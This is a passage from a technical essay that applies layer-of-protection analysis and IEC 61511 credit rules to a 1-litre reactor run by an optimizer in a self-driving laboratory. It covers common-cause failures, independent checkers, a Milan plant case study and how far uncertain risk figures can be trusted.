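In the second scenario, the cooling works, but the optimizer or its software sends a condition that the reactor cannot safely handle, such as a reagent concentration three times too high. This happens once a year. With no credit for the bound, the result is

$$1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.0001\ \text{a year},$$

ten times the target. If the analyst adds the bound as another layer and gives it a failure probability of 0.01, the result becomes 0.000001, ten times better than the target. The laboratory has not changed any equipment. Everything depends on whether the bound has earned the 0.01.

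The calculation makes sense only if "once a year" is how often the software would send hazardous conditions to the equipment with no bound in place. If it is how often those conditions actually reach the equipment, the figure already excludes the ones the bound stopped, and crediting the bound would count its successes twice.

Even then, the bound must be independent of whatever produced the bad proposal. Let $s$ be the share of hazardous conditions that come from a fault which also defeats the bound. If the bound misses 1% of the rest, its real failure probability is

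$$P_{\text{bound}} = s + (1 - s) \times 0.01.$$

If 30% of the hazardous conditions come from shared faults, this figure is about 0.31, and the expected rate of injury is 0.00003 a year, which misses the target. The share has to be below about 9% for the figure to reach even 0.1, and there would have to be no shared faults for it to reach 0.01.

A bound inside the optimizer can share a fault with the proposal it checks, because both may use the same code or data, and a learned bound may also use the same statistical model. If they share code, one mistake in converting grams to moles can produce a concentrated recipe and also cause the bound to calculate too low a concentration. If they share data and someone types a heat of reaction as 15 kJ per mole instead of 150, a constraint on heat allows ten times too much reagent. If they share a model that underestimates the heat, it can predict that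 a dangerous condition is both productive and safe.

Using a probability of failure on demand also assumes that demands arise independently of the safeguard's weaknesses. An optimizer can violate this assumption because it searches the permitted region for high scores, and if the bound has a gap where yields are good, the search will tend to find it. A bound may fail in only 1% of possible conditions, yet the optimizer could spend half its campaign in that 1%.

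A simulation can have this weakness too. Delley and colleagues' digital twin also includes limits on stirring speeds and chemical compatibility, which should catch many mistakes. But an agent that revises its plan until it passes in the twin will keep any error that the twin also contains, as happened with the dye left on the pipette tips. *Safe-SDL*, whose checks also rely on a digital twin, lists among the risks sensor failures that corrupt a system's picture of the laboratory.

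### The limit in IEC 61511

The standard limits the credit for ordinary control software even if it passes the independence test. Kenexis explains that a protective function in the basic control system may count for at most a tenfold reduction in risk, which means a failure probability no lower than 0.1. The analyst may count only one such function if the control system caused the event, or two if something else did.

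These clauses concern plant control systems, but an optimizer that sends set points to ordinary controllers does much the same job, and it would be odd to give a research program more credit than an industrial control system. The analysis therefore cannot give the bound a credit of 0.01 unless the laboratory builds it as a safety instrumented system, which would make it separate from the optimizer.

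With a credit of 0.1, the hazardous-condition scenario has a frequency of 0.00001 a year, which just meets the target. But if the target covers the whole reactor, the laboratory has to add the scenario frequencies together, and the two already total 0.00002 a year, twice the target.

The analyst might instead lower the initiating frequency, arguing that a good bound makes hazardous conditions rarer, but the standard limits this too. According to Kenexis, the assumed rate of dangerous failures caused by an ordinary control system can't be lower than 0.00001 an hour, or about one in 11 years. Most companies round this to 0.1 a year. Marszal concedes that this is pessimistic for the hardware, since at that rate a small plant with 100 control loops would have about ten such failures a year. But companies often change ordinary control loops without a formal review, so the figure has to allow for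 human error. An equally pessimistic figure is probably right for research software, because a student may edit it on the afternoon before a run.

At a frequency of 0.1 a year, the result is again 0.00001. The analyst has to choose between lowering the frequency and counting the bound as a layer. Doing both gives 0.000001 but credits the same few lines of code twice.

Software can do more to protect against the seized pump. Since the control system did not cause that failure, a program that stops the feed when the coolant flow drops could count as a tenfold reduction in risk, provided that it has its own flow sensor and does not act through the trip's equipment. The estimated accident frequency would then fall from 0.00001 to 0.000001 a year. In this scenario, even a program of a few lines would reduce the risk more than the most sophisticated bound on the optimizer's proposals.

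### What a separate checker would need

To earn a credit of 0.1 against the optimizer's own mistakes, a checker has to be separate where it matters. A note in IEC 61511 lists the items to consider, including processors, input and output modules, programs, networks, databases, engineering tools and the tools for bypassing a safeguard. For the 1-litre reactor, this might mean the following:

| What the bound and the proposal share | One fault that defeats both | What a separate checker would have |
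|---|---|---|
| Computer | A crash leaves the last bad command in force | Its own small computer, and a feed pump that stops without its approval |
| Program | A conversion error hides the real concentration | Separately written code that reads the final command to the pump |
| Data | A mistyped heat of reaction | Its own limits, which another person enters from calorimetry |
| Model | An underestimate of the heat | Fixed limits that do not depend on the optimizer's results |
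| Editing tools | One login changes the search space and the limit | A key or an account that the optimizer's users do not have |

A second copy of the optimizer's own check would add very little. The standard does not treat a standby controller as independent of the main one, because the two share parts and may have the same undetected faults.

Marszal is less strict about the processor. In his fault-tree calculations, two control-system functions that share a processor but have separate sensors, input cards, output cards and valves can together reduce risk a hundredfold, though not a thousandfold. That allowance suits an industrial controller, but a shared processor is a much bigger weakness on a laboratory computer that also runs the optimizer, a browser and data analysis.

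The system Liu and colleagues built in Toronto has part of this separation. The instrument's own computer keeps a list of approved methods, and the agent has no direct access to that computer, so an error in the agent's reasoning cannot add a method. For a reactor, the list would have to include limits on concentration, temperature and feed rate, which somebody would have to work out from the chemistry.

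The checker also needs regular tests, which are quick to run in software. A checker that missed 10% of hazardous commands would have only about a 5% chance of rejecting 29 in a row, since $0.9^{29} \approx 0.05$. A laboratory could therefore disconnect the pump and send the checker 29 forbidden recipes. If the checker rejected them all, the laboratory would have reasonable support, within minutes, for a failure probability of at most 0.1. The recipes have to resemble the optimizer's real mistakes, because rejecting 29 set points of 500 °C would not show that the checker can catch a plausible recipe with the wrong solvent.

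### A set-point limiter in Milan

Gasparotto's analysis credits a software limit as a layer of protection in a real plant. *Addressing Safety and Risk Mitigation in Academic Laboratories* (Gasparotto, Grainca and colleagues, 2024) presents the plant as a case study. The plant, at the University of Milan, turns hydrogen and carbon monoxide or carbon dioxide into liquid fuels. One or two people usually run it, including doctoral and undergraduate students. It runs around the clock for five days and then stops for cleaning, so someone has to reset the controllers by hand every week, without a written procedure.

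One scenario in the analysis starts with a wrong set point on a gas-flow controller, an error expected once a year. Too much gas can raise the pressure and cause a leak, a fire or poisoning. The plant already had a valve that closes when detectors sense gas (failure probability 0.028) and a fume hood (0.1). With both layers, the expected accident frequency was 0.0028 a year, 28 times the target of 0.0001. Another layer with a failure probability of 0.1 would still have left the frequency at almost three times the target.

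Gasparotto proposed adding a relief device, with a failure probability of 0.1, and a limiter that would stop operators from entering a set point above a maximum chosen by the head of the project or the maintenance manager. With a failure probability of 0.0001 for the limiter, the calculated frequency falls to 0.000000028 a year, or once in about 36 million years.

That figure for the limiter comes from a reliability database, where it describes a digital input channel, which is a single electronic component. The limiter can also fail because the authorized person enters the wrong maximum or forgets to change it for a new experiment. If the limiter counts as part of the ordinary control system, IEC 61511 does not allow a failure probability below 0.1. The estimated frequency is then 0.000028 a year, which still meets the target, while the frequency without the limiter is 0.00028 a year and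 misses it. The limiter is therefore worth installing, although the database figure made the margin look a thousand times larger than it was.

The limiter is also arguably more independent than a bound inside an optimizer, because the student whose slip is the initiating event cannot change the maximum. In the laboratory with the 1-litre reactor, the same optimizer program produces the proposal and contains the limit.

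For a power cut, the Milan analysis multiplies the failure probabilities of two relief valves, 0.01 each, to get 0.0001. Bridges and colleagues allow 0.001 for a pair of full-size relief valves, presumably because whatever blocks one is likely to block the other. The scenario meets its target with either figure. But a possible shared failure raises the estimate tenfold even for two simple mechanical devices, and a trip and a relief valve can share a more serious failure.

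### When the trip and the relief fail together

The trip and the relief valve on the 1-litre reactor have no parts in common, but the designer sized and set both for the reactions that people knew about. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a hazardous condition involves unknown chemistry that defeats both of them. The trip may act too late, for instance, and the gas may form faster than the valve can release it. The hazardous-condition scenario then becomes

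$$1 \times \left[0.05 + 0.95 \times (0.1 \times 0.01)\right] \times 0.1 \approx 0.005\ \text{a year}.$$

That is about one serious injury every 200 years, 500 times the target rate. If the same 5% applied to the cooling-failure scenario, its frequency would rise from 0.00001 to 0.0005 a year, though somebody is more likely to have tested a permitted recipe.

Nobody knows whether 5% is right, but the conclusion does not depend on the exact figure. Independent failures disable both the trip and the relief valve in one case out of 1,000. If a shared failure is more likely than that, it contributes more to the risk than all the independent failures together. A laboratory that explores new mixtures every night would have trouble arguing that its chance of a chemical surprise is below one in 1,000.

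The usual improvements then have little effect, as the following changes to the scenario show:

| Change | Serious injuries a year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0051 |
| A trip that is ten times as reliable | 0.0050 |
| A separate checker that stops 90% of the known hazards | 0.0050 |
| Calorimetry that cuts the chance of a surprise from 5% to 0.5% | 0.0006 |
| An enclosure that holds in nine bursts out of ten | 0.0005 |
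| Ten times fewer hazardous conditions of every kind | 0.0005 |
| The last three together | 0.000006 |

Only the combination of the last three meets the target. The enclosure is probably the best value for a 1-litre reactor, because it works whichever reaction bursts the vessel. It must withstand the pressure and the fragments, though, and a fume hood sash may not.

Reducing the trip's failure probability from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the risk by only 2%, although it would have brought the scenario down to the target without the shared failure. A laboratory that relied on the simple calculation, which leaves out the shared failure, could therefore spend its whole safety budget on a more reliable trip with little effect on the risk.

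### More experiments, more demands

The initiating frequency depends on how many experiments the laboratory runs. If it runs eight a night on 125 nights, that is 1,000 a year, and if one in 1,000 is hazardous, it has one hazardous condition a year. Ten times as many experiments with the same proportion hazardous would produce ten. The simple calculation, which leaves out unknown chemistry, then gives 0.001 serious injuries a year instead of 0.0001.

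For frequent demands, this calculation is too pessimistic. Bridges and colleagues apply a different one when demands on the first layer come more than twice as often as its tests. As in the earlier example of a trip needed every week, the rate of unprotected events is then roughly the rate at which the trip breaks. A yearly test and an average failure probability of 0.1 imply $2 \times 0.1 / 1 = 0.2$ dangerous failures a year. The result is

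$$0.2 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.0002\ \text{a year},$$

a fifth of the simple figure but still 20 times the target.

This correction does not help against unknown chemistry, because an unexpected reaction can injure someone even when no equipment has failed. Ten hazardous conditions a year with a 5% chance of a surprise give 10 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.05 serious injuries a year, or one in 20 years. Running ten times as many experiments gives ten times as many chances of an unexpected reaction.

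A good bound is valuable mainly because it reduces the number of hazardous conditions, even if it earns little credit as a layer in LOPA. Which conditions it removes matters as much as how many. Of the ten hazardous conditions a year, 9.5 on average involve known chemistry and 0.5 involve a surprise. A bound that blocks only known hazards might remove nine of the 9.5. The trip would then act once a year instead of ten times, and the laboratory would feel much safer. But the expected number of injuries would stay at about 0.05 a year, because all the surprises would still get through. To lower that number, the bound has to keep the optimizer within mixtures that somebody has tested.

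A laboratory can measure part of this by having its software log every trip, since each trip is a demand. Automatic logging helps because people often don't report near misses. Bridges and colleagues estimate that companies report only about two near misses for each loss event, when there should be 20 to 100. If the log shows no demands in $T$ years, the true rate is below about $3/T$ with 95% confidence. Three years without a demand therefore support a rate of no more than about one hazardous condition a year. Supporting a rate of 0.1 a year would take 30 years without a demand, or one year without a demand across 30 similar reactors.

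### How far to trust the result

The most obvious objection to this analysis is that its numbers are made up. Published figures would help less than one might hope, since Bridges and colleagues think that any such figure may be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Because the same managers, technicians and habits affect every layer, the errors may not cancel, though analysts often assume they do. The laboratory would have a serious injury every year if all four figures in the hazardous-condition scenario were ten times too low, and one every 100 million years if all were ten times too high.

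Bridges and colleagues go further and call any result below 0.0001 a year "meaningless and not supportable". Their evidence comes from nuclear power, where safety studies put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in a million per reactor each year. They count eight meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years, which is nearly 1,000 times the predicted rate. Three of the eight are unpublished, but the other five alone still give more than 500 times the predicted rate. By their standard, no calculation could show that the 1-litre reactor meets its target of 0.00001.

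They reply that LOPA is still useful for choosing between options, and advise "not believing the numbers but believing the comparison". This argument works well for some of the comparisons here. The enclosure helps more than a better trip whether the chance of a surprise is 5% or 1%, and the bound does nothing about a seized pump whatever the pump's failure rate. But the argument is little help to a laboratory that wants to show that its reactor is safe enough to run unattended, because that decision depends on the number itself.

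Uncertain figures are also easy to adjust. Bridges and colleagues describe analysts who "cook" a result that misses the target by adding factors such as the chance that nobody is nearby. They prefer to leave such factors out. Without the 0.1 for presence, the cooling failure comes to 0.0001 a year and the hazardous condition to 0.001, both unacceptable. In a self-driving laboratory, the optimizer bound is probably the most tempting factor to add, because it already exists and nobody has a failure rate for it.

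Sparse data are a problem in industry as well. The Mary Kay O'Connor Process Safety Center at Texas A&M University describes the inputs to LOPA as sometimes uncertain, imprecise or sparse, and has explored Bayesian estimation as a supplement. In a simple version, the laboratory starts with a guess of one hazardous condition a year and gives that guess the weight of one year's experience. After three years without such a condition, the estimate falls to one event in four years, or 0.25 a year. If one occurs in that time, the estimate is 0.5 a year. Updating the guess is better than keeping it unchanged, but it assumes that next year's chemistry will resemble this year's.

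The changing recipes are the hardest objection to answer. Mocellin and colleagues write that an academic laboratory can rarely carry out a full LOPA for every experiment. They propose a quicker index that scores a plant in four areas and averages the results, with positive scores for higher risk. The index shows where to look more closely but does not replace LOPA. The Milan plant scored 0 for substances and process, +1.25 for equipment and modifications, +1.5 for operations and people, and +0.25 for technical barriers and emergency readiness. Temporary hoses, limited supervision and disabled safeguards added more to the score than the chemistry did. That profile fits a plant with well-known reactions, but a campaign that changes solvents every night would presumably score worse on chemistry.

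Analysing each recipe separately is even less realistic when an optimizer runs eight a night. The laboratory can instead analyse the worst recipe the search space allows and repeat the analysis only when somebody enlarges the space. This is manageable if the space has a clear worst case, such as the highest concentration of the most energetic reagent in the lowest-boiling solvent. With dozens of reagents and solvents, nobody may be able to tell which combination is worst. The laboratory then has to divide the search space into smaller campaigns that it can analyse, or use a reactor so small and well enclosed that the worst recipe cannot hurt anyone.
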